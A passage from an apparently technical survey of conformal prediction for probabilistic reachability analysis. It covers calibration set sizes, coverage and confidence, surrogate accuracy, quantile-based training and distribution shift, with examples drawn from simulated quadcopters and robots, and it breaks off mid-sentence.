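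With 19 trajectories and a 95% target, the coverage is below x with probability x¹⁹. About one calibration set in twenty therefore gives a margin that covers less than 85.4% of new trajectories, a failure rate almost three times the intended 5%. With 10,000 trajectories, almost half of all calibration sets still give coverage below 95%, but nearly always by less than half a percentage point. Hashemi and colleagues used a calibration set of this size on the periodic system and measured 95.05% coverage, which is well inside the expected range.

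For the quadcopter, one can find the chance of missing the target by counting. The margin covers less than 99.99% if fewer than two of the 20,000 calibration trajectories belong to the worst 0.01% of all trajectories. On average two do, and the probability that none or only one does is about

e⁻²(1 + 2) = 0.41.

In the worst 5% of cases, the margin misses more than 2.4 trajectories in 10,000, although the target allows only one.

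### Why a small variance can mislead

Hashemi and colleagues (2024) remark that 10,000 calibration trajectories give tight guarantees for any ε, because the variance of the Beta distribution is then at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a standard deviation of half a percentage point. That error is small at a target of 95%, where the allowed failure rate is five percentage points. At a target of 99.99%, an error of half a point would be 50 times the allowed failure rate of 0.01 points.

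The actual standard deviation at 99.99% is far below this general bound. With 10,000 trajectories it is about 0.01 percentage points, which is as large as the allowed failure rate. The remark is therefore correct about coverage in absolute terms but wrong about the failure rate, which matters more to an engineer who chose 99.99% to make failures rare.

Relative to ε, the standard deviation of the failure rate is approximately

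1/√(εL).

Keeping the standard deviation of the failure rate to 10% of the target rate ε requires εL = 100, where L is the number of calibration trajectories. That is about 2,000 trajectories at 95% coverage, 10,000 at 99% and one million at 99.99%. The quadcopter experiment had εL = 2, so the standard deviation of its failure rate is 71% of the target.

A large test set can show what coverage a particular calibration set achieved. Hashemi and colleagues simulated 300,000 further quadcopter trajectories and found that 99.99% of them had scores within the quantile. Allowing for rounding, this means between 15 and 45 failures, where the target allows 30, so their calibration set did not produce coverage far below the target. They also report that the region contained all of 10,000 test trajectories. This is much weaker evidence, because even a region that misses an average of 2.4 trajectories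 in 10,000 would pass that test about 9% of the time.

The check used 15 times as many trajectories as the calibration. An engineer who can run 300,000 more simulations could instead add them to the calibration set and reduce the relative standard deviation to 18%. Keeping some for a separate test is still useful, because a test can also reveal programming mistakes that the theory does not cover.

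### Adding a confidence level

An engineer can ask that the region computed from the calibration set have coverage of at least 1−ε, with confidence 1−β over the draw of that set. For β = 0.05, at most one calibration set in twenty may give a region with coverage below 1−ε.

The simplest way to get this guarantee is to use the largest calibration score. The margin then falls short only if all L calibration trajectories avoid the worst fraction ε, which has probability (1−ε)ᴸ. Setting this to at most β gives

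L ≥ ln β / ln(1−ε).

For 95% confidence, the formula requires 59 trajectories at 95% coverage, 299 at 99% and 29,956 at 99.99%. These counts are about three times the minimum for marginal coverage.

The 2024 Van der Pol experiment used 30,000 calibration trajectories, just enough for 95% confidence in 99.99% coverage with the largest score. But the marginal formula selects the third-largest score, which gives only 58% confidence. For the quadcopter, with 20,000 trajectories, using the largest score instead of the second-largest would have raised the confidence from 59% to 86%.

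With a larger calibration set, it is possible to use a score below the largest. The score of rank ℓ gives the required confidence if there is at most a probability β that L−ℓ or fewer of the L calibration trajectories belong to the worst fraction ε. Standard software can compute this binomial probability. With 10,000 trajectories at 95% coverage, this condition raises the rank from 9,501 to about 9,537.

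Lindemann and colleagues also describe two formulas that avoid this computation. One raises the coverage level in the ordinary quantile formula by √(ln(1/β)/(2L)). In the example with 10,000 trajectories, this gives a rank of about 9,620, which makes the margin wider than the exact rule does. The formula works especially badly for small ε. At 99.99% coverage and 95% confidence, it gives a finite quantile only with about 150 million trajectories. The other formula, which Lindemann and colleagues recommend for small ε, adds

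√(2ε ln(1/β)/L) + 2 ln(1/β)/L

to the coverage level and needs about 171,000. Since the exact rule needs 29,956, an engineer with expensive trajectories has good reason to use it.

### How the calibration set changes the width

A larger calibration set gives a better estimate of the score's true quantile, but it doesn't reduce the surrogate's errors. The width of the margin therefore settles at a fixed value as L grows. For large L, the standard deviation of the calibrated quantile is approximately

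√(ε(1−ε)/L) / f(q),

where f(q) is the probability density of the score at its true quantile q. If the density is high, many scores lie close to q, and moving up or down by a few ranks hardly changes the value. If the density is low, neighbouring scores are far apart and the same move changes the value a lot. Heavy tails have a low density far out, so they make the width depend most on chance.

The following table gives this standard deviation as a share of q for three kinds of score. The first two are the absolute values of a Gaussian and a Laplace error. The third has a very heavy tail and exceeds any r ≥ 1 with probability 1/r².

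| Score | 95% coverage, L = 1,000 | 99.99% coverage, L = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian error | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Laplace error | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Tail of 1/r² | 6.9% | 35% |

The formula is rough when only two scores are expected beyond the quantile, as in the last column. For the heaviest tail, it gives 35%, while an exact calculation gives 65%. Two engineers who calibrate the same surrogate separately could then easily get margins that differ by a factor of two.

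Small calibration sets also make the margin wider on average. For Laplace errors at 95% coverage, the exact values are as follows.

| Calibration trajectories | Average margin compared with true quantile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18% wider | 42% |
| 199 | 1.6% wider | 11% |
| 1,999 | 0.2% wider | 3.3% |

Increasing the number of trajectories from 19 to 199 removes most of the average excess, and increasing it further to 1,999 mainly makes the result more repeatable. Beyond that, getting a smaller region at this coverage level requires improving the surrogate, the score or the set computation.

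Adding a confidence level widens the margin because it requires a higher-ranked score. With 10,000 trajectories at 95% coverage, the extra 36 ranks widen the margin for Laplace errors by about 2.5%. With 30,000 trajectories at 99.99% coverage, using the largest score instead of the third-largest widens it by about 16% on average. For errors with a 1/r² tail, the same change makes the average margin 2.7 times as wide. More trajectories would reduce this widening, since the exact rule could then use a score closer to the true quantile.

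### Dividing a fixed budget

If trajectories are quick to simulate, an engineer can generate as many as training and calibration need. For the 2023 quadcopter, training took far longer than generating the calibration set, so there was little reason to keep that set small. The split between training and calibration matters when trajectories come from a slow simulator or from hardware, because a trajectory used for calibration can't also be used for training.

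The coverage level sets the minimum number of calibration flights. Coverage of 99.99% requires at least 9,999, which would leave only one of 10,000 flights for training. Coverage of 95% requires far fewer, so the split can be chosen to keep the margin small and stable. If the scores have a Laplace tail, chance changes the margin by about 4.6% with 1,000 calibration flights and by about 2.1% with 5,000. But the larger calibration set reduces the training set from 9,000 flights to 5,000. If the surrogate's errors shrink with the fourth root of the number of training flights, this reduction makes both the errors and the margin 16% larger, and 1,000 calibration flights are the better choice. If noise already causes nearly all of the error, the surrogate hardly gains from more training data, so 5,000 calibration flights are better.

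An engineer can check whether the surrogate needs more training data by training one surrogate on half of the existing data and another on all of it, then comparing their errors on a separate batch. A large difference means that training still benefits from more data.

The 2024 experiments range from 100,000 training and 10,000 calibration trajectories for the periodic system to 40,000 training and 30,000 calibration trajectories for the Van der Pol oscillator. The difference is at least partly due to the oscillator experiment's higher coverage level of 99.99%, at which 10,000 calibration trajectories would have been barely usable.

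Retraining the surrogate on all the data after calibration would probably make it more accurate, but it would invalidate the margin and leave no unused trajectories to compute a new one.

### Covering trajectories and covering the reachable set

A region can contain 95% of trajectories while others reach states far outside it. Suppose a controller makes the quadcopter flip over when it starts in one corner of the initial set, and 0.5% of random starts lie in that corner. In a calibration set of 10,000 flights, about 50 flip and have very large scores. At 95% coverage, the rule excludes the largest 499 scores, so the flips have almost no influence on the margin. A million calibration flights would give the same result. At 99.9% coverage, the region would have to include some of the flips and would be much larger.

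*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) examines how many samples are needed to recover the reachable set itself. It measures accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. This distance is large if the estimate omits a reachable state far from every state it includes, even if the omitted state is improbable.

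Without further assumptions, no number of samples is enough, because a thin spike of the reachable set can have an arbitrarily small probability. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the loop has no noise and that every point of the initial set lies in a ball of some fixed radius contained in the set. They also assume that the sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere, and that the dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor e^(λT) over a time T, where λ is a Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion.

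Let R be the radius of an n-dimensional ball with the same volume as the initial set. Under these assumptions, the states within a distance r of any reachable state have a probability of at least

ρ · (r / (2R e^(λT)))ⁿ,

provided that r is not too large. Liu and colleagues use this bound to turn coverage into geometric accuracy. If a region misses less probability than this, it must contain some point within r of every reachable state.

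In many dimensions, the bound does not rule out missed states far outside a conformal region, even at a high coverage level. The next table assumes uniform sampling from a ball-shaped initial set and gives distances as multiples of the stretched radius Re^(λT). Its last column gives the size of the smallest calibration set that allows a coverage level high enough to rule out missed states farther away than 0.1.

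| State dimensions | Greatest distance of a missed state at 99.99% coverage | Calibration trajectories for a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | about 400 |
| 6 | 0.43 | about 64 million |
| 12 | 0.93 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |

The table shows worst cases. In most loops, a region with 99.99% coverage will be closer to the missed states than the table suggests, but coverage alone does not guarantee this.

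Liu and colleagues derive a sufficient number of samples for any estimate that contains all the sampled end states. They cover the reachable set with small balls, use the probability bound to show that each ball very probably contains a sample, and add up the balls' probabilities of being empty. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of samples grows as (e^(λT)R/r)ⁿ, which is exponential in both the dimension n and the time horizon T.

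They also prove that no method based on independent samples can avoid this growth in general. To estimate the set within r with confidence 1−β, some systems require at least

½ · (e^(λT)R / (2r))ⁿ · ln(1/(2β))

samples. Suppose distances can double over the horizon, r is a tenth of R and the confidence is 95%. The bound is then 115 samples in two dimensions, 1.15 million in six and more than a trillion in twelve. The sufficient number is much larger, about 84,000 in two dimensions, because the two formulas differ by a constant factor of more than 8ⁿ.

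The proof of the lower bound uses two initial sets, each a ball with a small hole, that differ only in where the hole is. Almost all samples are equally likely under both sets, so it takes many samples to tell them apart. But verifying safety doesn't require knowing where the hole is, because the full ball contains both sets and would be a safe region, even though its Hausdorff error is too large. The theorem therefore limits how precisely one can recover the reachable set, but doesn't rule out that a somewhat larger region could contain all of it with far fewer samples. The inflated region might do so, since the surrogate flowpipe includes a prediction for every initial state, not only the sampled ones. This depends on how well the surrogate predicts between the samples, and calibration provides little information about rare failures there.

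Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, whose states have four, six and eight dimensions. They compared uniform sampling with adversarial sampling, which uses earlier results to choose initial states that are likely to extend the known set. Their fitted error curves imply that halving the Hausdorff error multiplies the number of samples needed by the following factors.

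| State dimensions | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

With uniform sampling, these factors are smaller than the 16, 64 and 256 that a rate of N^(−1/n) for N samples would give, but they rise steeply with the dimension. Adversarial sampling makes them smaller, but they still rise. The experiment covers one kind of robot and three values of the dimension, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

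The theorems do not apply directly to the hovering quadcopter, because it is noisy and its initial set varies in only six of the twelve dimensions and so has no volume. Without noise, those six dimensions would presumably determine how many samples are needed.

Adversarial samples cannot go into the calibration set, because their scores are not exchangeable with those of ordinary runs, but they can still help an engineer look for dangerous states that a conformal region has missed.

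## How the surrogate's accuracy changes the region

The coverage guarantee holds for any surrogate, so accuracy affects only the size of the region, but that effect can be very large. When Nath and colleagues compared liftings for the hopping robot, the polynomial model had a root-mean-square error of about 2,700 in the robot's height over the first five steps, while the neural network's error was about 0.01 over a much longer run. Calibration would still give the polynomial model the required coverage, but its region would be too large to be useful.

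A learned model without calibration has no such guarantee. Nath and colleagues tested a simple steered vehicle with a controller based on DeepReach, which approximates safe sets with a neural network. Only 70% of the controller's 250 runs were safe.

### The noise floor

Part of the prediction error does not come from the surrogate. Let m(s₀) be the average of all real trajectories that start at s₀. The prediction error of a trajectory σ is then

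σ − F(s₀) = [σ − m(s₀)] + [m(s₀) − F(s₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of noise in this particular run, and the second is the surrogate's own error. Training can reduce only the second, because the initial state carries no information about later disturbances. For example, in the scalar system x₁ = 0.8x₀ + w, with w uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], the surrogate 0.8x₀ has no error of its own, but its 95% margin still has a half-width of 0.095 from the noise alone.

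Improving the surrogate's accuracy has diminishing returns well before the surrogate is perfect. Suppose the noise and the surrogate's error are independent Gaussian variables, each with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% half-width is then 2.77. Halving the error's standard deviation reduces the half-width by 21%, to 2.19, and halving it again reduces the half-width by only another 8%.

Over many steps, noise accumulates and the initial state may lose its influence. If the scalar system repeats its step with fresh noise, the initial state explains 98% of the variance after one step, 30% after ten and 0.5% after twenty. By then, even the best surrogate is nearly constant. A controller that holds a quadcopter in place presumably also reduces the initial state's influence on the late time steps.

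An engineer with a simulator can measure the noise floor by running the loop twice from each of many initial states. Half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates the noise variance. If the surrogate's mean squared error is already close to that value, a larger network will hardly help. The prediction error of the linear surrogate in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* also splits into noise and model error, and only the model error depends on the initial state. With an exact model, the errors would have the same distribution from every initial state.

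### Why the mean squared error can mislead

Most surrogates are trained to minimise the mean squared error, but the margin depends on a quantile of the error. Suppose surrogate A is wrong by 1 on every flight, while surrogate B is wrong by 0.1 on 90% of flights and by 3 on the rest. B has the lower mean squared error, 0.91 compared with 1. At 95% coverage, B needs a half-width of 3 and A needs 1. At 85% coverage, B needs 0.1 and A still needs 1, so the choice between them depends on ε.

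The difference matters most at high coverage levels, where the tail of the error distribution determines the quantile. A Gaussian and a Laplace error, each with a mean squared error of 1, have similar 95% half-widths, 1.96 and 2.12. At 99.99% the half-widths are 3.89 and 6.51.

A small mean squared error limits the margin only loosely. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of errors can exceed the root-mean-square error divided by √ε. This limit is 4.5 times the root-mean-square error at 95% coverage and 100 times at 99.99%.

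### Training for the quantile

In 2024 Hashemi and colleagues replaced the squared error with a loss that targets the quantile. Training adjusts the network's weights, the scales αⱼ in the score R = maxⱼ αⱼ|eⱼ|, and a number q that tracks the quantile of the training scores. Without distribution shift, and apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set, the loss is

c · Σᵢ [(1−ε) max(Rᵢ − q, 0) + ε max(q − Rᵢ, 0)] + q · (1/α₁ + … + 1/αₙₖ),

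where i runs over the trajectories in a training batch and c is a large constant.

Minimising the first term, the pinball loss, moves q to the correct quantile. At 95% coverage, each score above q adds 0.95 per unit of distance to the loss, and each score below q adds 0.05. Raising q slightly therefore reduces the loss from scores above it and increases the loss from scores below it. With 100 scores, these effects balance when five lie above q and 95 below, because 5 × 0.95 = 95 × 0.05. Lindemann and colleagues write the same expression as a linear program, so that an engineer can minimise a quantile over other design parameters.

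Minimizing the second term, the sum of the margin's half-widths, lowers q and leaves more scores above it. The network must then reduce those scores to lower the pinball term, so training concentrates on the worst trajectories. Raising a score that lies below q also slightly lowers the pinball term, but this doesn't widen the margin.

The second term pulls q slightly too low. When the terms balance, a batch of M trajectories has εM + S/c scores above q instead of εM, where S is the sum of the 1/αⱼ, so c has to be large. This does not reduce coverage, because calibration replaces q with a quantile from fresh trajectories.

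As written, the loss can also approach zero however inaccurate the surrogate is. This happens if q is zero and all the scales shrink towards zero, because the scores shrink with them. Holding the sum of the scales fixed would prevent this. The published results show no sign of such a collapse.

At higher coverage levels, fewer training trajectories lie above the quantile, so the loss provides less information for training the network. Of the 100,000 training trajectories in the test at 95%, about 5,000 lie above the quantile. The quadcopter and Van der Pol surrogates had 40,000 training trajectories each, so at 99.99% at most about four lie above it. A network can fit four trajectories individually without improving on new ones.

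### The test against squared-error training

Hashemi and colleagues compared the two losses on a system with two variables and periodic motion:

xₖ₊₁ = 0.985yₖ + sin(0.5xₖ) − 0.6 sin(xₖ + yₖ) − 0.07 + 0.01v₁

yₖ₊₁ = 0.985xₖ + cos(0.5yₖ) − 0.6 cos(xₖ + yₖ) − 0.07 + 0.01v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are standard Gaussian noise, so even a perfect surrogate would have errors with a standard deviation of at least 0.01 at every step. The initial states fill a square with sides of 1. Both surrogates had the same architecture and were trained on 100,000 trajectories of 50 steps. The approximate star-set method bounded each surrogate's outputs over 400 pieces of the initial square.

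At the 95% level, the plots show a tighter region for the surrogate trained with the quantile loss. For each of 300,000 trajectories, Hashemi and colleagues also computed R · (1/α₁ + … + 1/αₙₖ)/(nK), the average half-width of a margin just large enough for that trajectory. The 95% quantile of this value was lower with the quantile loss. They gave no numbers for either difference.

The quantile-trained surrogate's region contained 96.31% of new trajectories, slightly more than the 95.05% whose scores were within the calibrated quantile. The gap was larger in the scalar example, where a 95% margin produced a region with 99.7% coverage. The shape of the flowpipe probably explains the difference. Two initial coordinates determine the prediction, so the flowpipe is a two-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space, and almost any large error points away from it. In the scalar example, the flowpipe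 is an interval on a line, and most large errors only move the state to another point inside the region.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The scales were trained only with the quantile loss, so part of the improvement may come from the scales. A cleaner test would set the scales by the same rule in both networks. Nath and colleagues went back to squared errors for ScaRe-Kro in 2026 and still obtained small regions, although their simulated systems have no random disturbances.

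### Three surrogates for one system

The quantile loss minimises the margin but does not account for the width of the surrogate flowpipe. For one known initial state this is the right goal, since the region is a single prediction plus the margin. Over all initial states, a smaller margin can come with a larger region. Three surrogates for the scalar system show this at the 95% level with unlimited calibration data.

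| Surrogate | Half-width of the margin | Width for one known initial state | Width over all initial states | Coverage over all initial states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.774 | 1.547 | 1.547 | 95% |
| 0.75x₀ | 0.118 | 0.237 | 1.737 | 99.7% |
| 0.8x₀ | 0.095 | 0.190 | 1.790 | 99.99% |

The perfect surrogate gives by far the tightest region for a known start and the loosest over all starts. For any slope a between 0 and 0.795, the half-width over all initial states is

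0.9 − √(0.02(0.8 − a)),

which grows as the slope approaches the true value of 0.8. A steeper surrogate widens the flowpipe by the full increase in slope. The margin shrinks by less, because it never had to cover the rarest errors.

Errors in the surrogate make the region smaller only when they understate the influence of the initial state. A surrogate with a slope of 1 exaggerates this influence, which enlarges both the flowpipe and the margin and gives a region of width 2.47. A penalty on the Lipschitz constant pushes the surrogate toward understating the influence, so in this example it would make the region over all initial states smaller.

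An engineer who only needs the region over all initial states can also score each trajectory by its distance from the whole surrogate flowpipe instead of from its own prediction. The guarantee still holds if the engineer computes the flowpipe before calibration. With the surrogate 0.75x₀, this reduces the width from 1.737 to 1.547, the same as for the constant surrogate. With 0.8x₀, the width falls to 1.6, which is the width of the flowpipe itself and therefore the minimum after inflation. However, this margin no longer gives a region for one known initial state.

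### When a surrogate still pays over all initial states

The constant surrogate wins in one dimension because the outcomes fill an interval, and an interval is also the shape of the margin. In more dimensions the outcomes can be a thin set that no box fits well. Suppose a vehicle's two position coordinates at some time step are

s₁ = x₀ + w₁ and s₂ = x₀ + w₂,

where x₀ is uniform on [−1, 1] and the noises are independent and uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. The positions lie close to a diagonal line. At 95% coverage, a constant surrogate with the largest error as its score gives a square with an area of 3.91. An exact surrogate gives a narrow band along the diagonal with an area of 0.82. The band excludes an obstacle at (0.7, −0.7), but the square does not.

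The range of each single coordinate is still about 11% wider with the surrogate, so the surrogate has no advantage here for a requirement on one variable, such as a minimum height. It helps with requirements that involve several variables or compare time steps. The reduction in volume also multiplies with the number of dimensions. With ten readings of x₀ with independent noise instead of two, the box has about 140 million times the volume of the surrogate's region.

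If the positions lie along a straight diagonal, a surrogate is unnecessary, because a box rotated to follow the diagonal is at least as small as the band. If the second coordinate is instead x₀² + w₂, the positions lie near a parabola. The two coordinates are then uncorrelated, even though x₀ almost determines both, so rotating the box does not help. A box with 95% coverage has an area of roughly 2, while the region from an exact surrogate follows the parabola and again has an area of about 0.82.

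The surrogate keeps this advantage only if the tool represents the curve accurately. A single convex set around the parabola, enlarged by the same margin, has an area of 1.96, which is no improvement on the box. The tool has to divide the initial set and keep a separate set for each piece, as Hashemi and colleagues did with 400 pieces.

### Regions fitted directly to samples

The constant surrogate is a simple case of a larger family of methods, which fit a region to sampled states without predicting anything from the initial state. These methods can use shapes far more flexible than a box. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) proposed one of them. It lists all products of the state variables up to some degree d in a vector v(x), averages v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the samples to get a matrix M, and computes

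r(x) = v(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(x).

This polynomial, the inverse of a Christoffel function, is small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse. The estimated reachable set contains every x with r(x) below a threshold. The set is an ellipsoid at degree 1, and higher degrees allow curved or separate parts.

Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, use r(x) as a nonconformity score. They compute the polynomial from training samples and take the largest score in a separate calibration set as the threshold. The earlier work used the same samples for both, and they believe its proof overlooks the resulting dependence. The earlier method also requires more samples as the number of polynomial terms grows. For 95% coverage with 99% confidence, in two dimensions and with degree 15, its formula gives about 332,000 samples.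 With conformal prediction, 90 calibration samples are enough for any degree and dimension, plus the training samples used to compute the polynomial.

Tebjou and colleagues tested the method on a reachable set that consists of four separate squares, using 8,000 training and 2,000 calibration samples. Every version guaranteed about 99.8% coverage at 99% confidence. The next table gives the share of unreachable points that each region included.

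| Score | Unreachable points included |
|---|---|
| Christoffel, degree 6 | 49.5% |
| Christoffel, degree 10 | 39.5% |
| Christoffel, degree 15 | 11.7% |
| Christoffel, degree 18 | 7.2% |
| Local outlier factor | 3.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | 65.7% |
| Isolation forest | 92.9% |

The local outlier factor, which compares how densely samples surround a point and its neighbours, gave the tightest region. It was less robust than the Christoffel polynomial when Tebjou and colleagues added outliers to the training set. They also tried a variant that uses all 1,000 samples for both steps. Compared with an 800/200 split, this raised the guaranteed coverage at degree 15 from 97.8% to 99.5%, but it also raised the share of wrongly included points from 12.7% to 46.6%.

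High dimensions are the main obstacle, because the method has to invert a matrix with as many rows as the vector v(x) has entries. At degree 15, v(x) has 136 entries in two dimensions and more than 17 million in twelve. For a whole quadcopter trajectory of 1,200 numbers, even degree 2 requires 721,801 entries and at least as many training samples. Tebjou and colleagues limit their method to one time step and say that it does not readily extend to long horizons. A surrogate avoids the problem because its input is only the initial state, however long the trajectory is.

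Scenario optimisation, another approach without a surrogate, finds the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains all the samples. For a box in m dimensions, the rank argument gives its coverage directly. A new point falls outside the box only if it is a new maximum or minimum in at least one coordinate. Each of these 2m events has probability 1/(N+1) with N samples, so the new point lies outside with probability at most 2m/(N+1). For the quadcopter's 1,200 numbers, 95% coverage then requires 47,999 trajectories, whereas a single conformal score requires 19. For other convex shapes, the number of free parameters replaces 2m. An ellipsoid has 90 free parameters in 12 dimensions and 721,800 in 1,200 dimensions.

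Convex shapes also fill in the hollow side of a curved set. Liu and colleagues note that the convex hull can extend beyond the reachable set by up to the depth of the deepest gap it fills, and more samples do not remove this excess. Nath and colleagues describe scenario optimisation as slower than reachability with Koopman models, but they cite earlier work for this rather than measuring it.

### Results on simulated robots

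Among surrogates with a conformal margin, ScaRe-Kro has the widest range of tests. This method, from Nath and colleagues, uses linear steps in a lifted space. The table gives the average logarithm of the volume, first with a margin calibrated for one reference trajectory and then with a margin shared by all references. The run time includes calibrating for one reference and computing the set, but not training.

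| System | Dimensions and steps | Target | Measured coverage | Run time | Log-volume, one reference | Log-volume, shared margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 × 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.3 s | −11.5 | −8.7 |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 × 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.4 s | −21.5 | −5.3 |
| Quadcopter | 12 × 200 | 99% | 100% | 0.7 s | −43.0 | −35.3 |
| Hopper | 11 × 225 | 99% | 100% | 11.0 s | −5.0 | −1.8 |
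| Swimmer | 28 × 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 21.4 s | 32.6 | 42.6 |

Volumes can't be compared across systems because the units and number of dimensions differ. Nath and colleagues ran both ScaRe-Kro and the 2024 method of Hashemi and colleagues, which uses a whole-trajectory network, on the same twelve-dimensional quadcopter. The average log-volume was −40.66 for ScaRe-Kro and −23.35 for the older method. If these are natural logarithms, the older method's region was about four times as wide in a typical dimension, with the largest excess in the angles and rotation rates.

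A baseline that uses only network verification tools and gives a deterministic rather than probabilistic guarantee took 36 minutes on this quadcopter and produced a region with a log-volume of −30.3. ScaRe-Kro's region was smaller even with the shared margin. On the planar quadcopter, the baseline took 60 seconds and its region had a log-volume of −18.7. ScaRe-Kro produced a smaller region there only when it calibrated for one reference. With the shared margin, its region was about nine times as wide as the baseline's in a typical dimension.

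The measured coverage is weaker evidence about efficiency than it seems. Each calibration set had 100 trajectories, so at the 99% level the calibrated quantile is the largest score. One in twenty such sets gives a margin that covers less than 97.1% of trajectories. Coverage of 100% therefore suggests the regions are larger than a 99% guarantee requires.

Nath and colleagues compared their method, ScaRe-Kro, with conformal prediction alone on the quadcopter and the hopper. The coverage of the purely conformal region varied around the target, while ScaRe-Kro's stayed at 100% for every size of calibration set. They take this as a sign that their method needs fewer samples. But both methods use the same rank rule, and a ScaRe-Kro region larger than necessary would explain the steadier coverage.

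They also report that the purely conformal regions missed the target by up to five percentage points with 1,000 samples. In theory, coverage at a 95% target varies between calibration sets of this size with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so the shortfall probably has another cause, such as a small number of test trajectories. They give no volumes for the purely conformal regions, so the comparison does not show whether the surrogate made the region over all initial states smaller.

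### Larger networks and looser bounds

Nath and colleagues say the older method's region is large because a multi-step network is hard to bound, not because its predictions are poor. Their figures combine the margin and the flowpipe, so they do not separate the two causes. The explanation is plausible, because Hashemi and colleagues considered their earlier network too large for accurate set computation.

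A larger network usually predicts better but is harder to bound. Suppose it reduces the margin's half-width from 0.12 to 0.10, while the surplus the tool adds on each side of the flowpipe rises from 0.02 to 0.06. The region then grows by 0.02 on each side, even though the surrogate is more accurate. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues kept to two or three hidden layers for a different reason, the risk that a deeper network would overfit. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* starts instead with a linear model. It lists as future work local models for parts of the state space, which would improve accuracy, and a less conservative propagation of sets.

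Before retraining, an engineer can check whether the flowpipe or the margin contributes more to the region's width. Running the surrogate from many random initial states is quick and gives a lower estimate of the true width of its reachable set. If the tool's enclosure is much wider than these predictions, using a smaller network or splitting the initial set into more pieces will help more than better accuracy. If the margin is the larger part and lies well above the noise floor, a more accurate surrogate can reduce it. Near the noise floor, a larger network can barely reduce the margin and can loosen the flowpipe.

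## Where the guarantee stops: single initial states, shifted distributions and new controllers

The coverage guarantee applies to a random trajectory drawn from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories. It doesn't apply directly to flights from one particular initial state, a real quadcopter that differs from its simulator, or a loop with a new controller. In these cases, an engineer has to accept a weaker guarantee, make further assumptions or collect more data.

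### Coverage for part of the initial set

Coverage is an average over the distribution from which the engineer samples initial states, so failures can cluster in one part of the initial set. Let A be a subset of initial states with probability p. Failures that start in A are only some of all failures, so

p · P(failure | start in A) ≤ ε, and therefore P(failure | start in A) ≤ ε/p.

At ε = 0.01, up to 10% of the trajectories from a subset of initial states with probability p = 0.1 can leave the region, if no trajectories from other initial states do. At p = 0.01 the bound is 100%, so the region could miss every trajectory from the subset and still meet its 99% target.

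Subsets this small are common when the initial set has several dimensions. The hovering quadcopter's initial set has six, and the states in the upper half of the range in all six have a combined probability of 1/64. The failure rate among these states can reach 64% at a coverage level of 99%, but only 0.64% at 99.99%, so a very high coverage level also limits failures in small subsets.

In the scalar system x₁ = 0.8x₀ + w, failures cluster at particular initial states. With the surrogate 0.75x₀ and a 95% target, the inflated region [−0.868, 0.868] covers 99.7% of next states overall. From x₀ = 1, the next state is uniform between 0.7 and 0.9, so the region contains it in only 84% of runs.

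The interval for one known initial state, 0.75x₀ ± 0.118, is much narrower but has the same weakness. It always contains the next state if x₀ is within about 0.37 of zero, but its coverage falls below 95% for the 43% of initial states that are more than 0.57 from zero.

According to Lindemann and colleagues, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. When initial states follow a continuous distribution, a calibration set almost never contains a trajectory that starts at exactly a given state, so the data would look the same whether the loop behaved well or badly from there.

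One sufficient assumption is that there are only finitely many possible inputs, since each can then have its own calibration data. Dividing the initial set into parts and calibrating each one separately uses the same idea. If the quadcopter's initial set is divided into 64 parts, an engineer needs at least 64 × 99 = 6,336 calibration trajectories for 99% coverage in each part. The guarantee still holds only on average within each part, and the engineer must choose the parts before seeing the calibration scores.

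### Scaling the score by a local error estimate

An engineer can also let the margin vary with the initial state. A second model, σ(s₀), is trained to estimate how large the surrogate's errors tend to be from s₀, and the score is the actual error divided by this estimate. If q is the calibrated quantile, the margin is qσ(s₀), which is wider where the surrogate is less accurate.

Conformalized quantile regression, a related method, trains two models to estimate a low and a high quantile of the outcome, then calibrates how far outcomes fall outside the interval between them. Lindemann and colleagues describe both methods and note that the guarantees of both are still marginal.

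How much scaling helps depends on the estimate. Suppose 90% of initial states are easy, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, and 10% are hard, with a standard deviation of 3. The results below assume a 95% target and ample calibration data.

| Estimated standard deviation, easy and hard states | Half-widths, easy and hard | Coverage of easy states | Coverage of hard states |
|---|---|---|---|
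| Same for both | 2.53 and 2.53 | 98.9% | 60% |
| 1 and 1.5 | 2.23 and 3.34 | 97.4% | 73% |
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 1.96 and 5.88 | 95% | 95% |

All three rows have 95% coverage overall, so an ordinary coverage test cannot distinguish them. The estimate is most likely to be wrong in rarely sampled parts of the initial set, where the second model has few training trajectories and marginal coverage gives the least protection. Even a correct estimate equalises only the typical size of the errors. If errors from the hard states also have heavier tails, the same multiple of σ covers fewer of their trajectories at high coverage levels.

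Scaling also complicates the set computation, because the margin added to the surrogate flowpipe now varies with the initial state. An engineer can split the initial set and enlarge each part's flowpipe by the largest margin in that part. If σ is a ReLU network, the tool that bounds the surrogate can also bound σ.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and reality

Calibration on simulated trajectories gives a guarantee for the simulator. To extend it to the deployed system, an engineer has to bound how much the two can differ. The simplest measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 95% of simulated scores are at most 4 and the total variation distance is 0.04, then at least 91% of real scores are at most 4.

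Total variation belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences. Hashemi and colleagues use the definition

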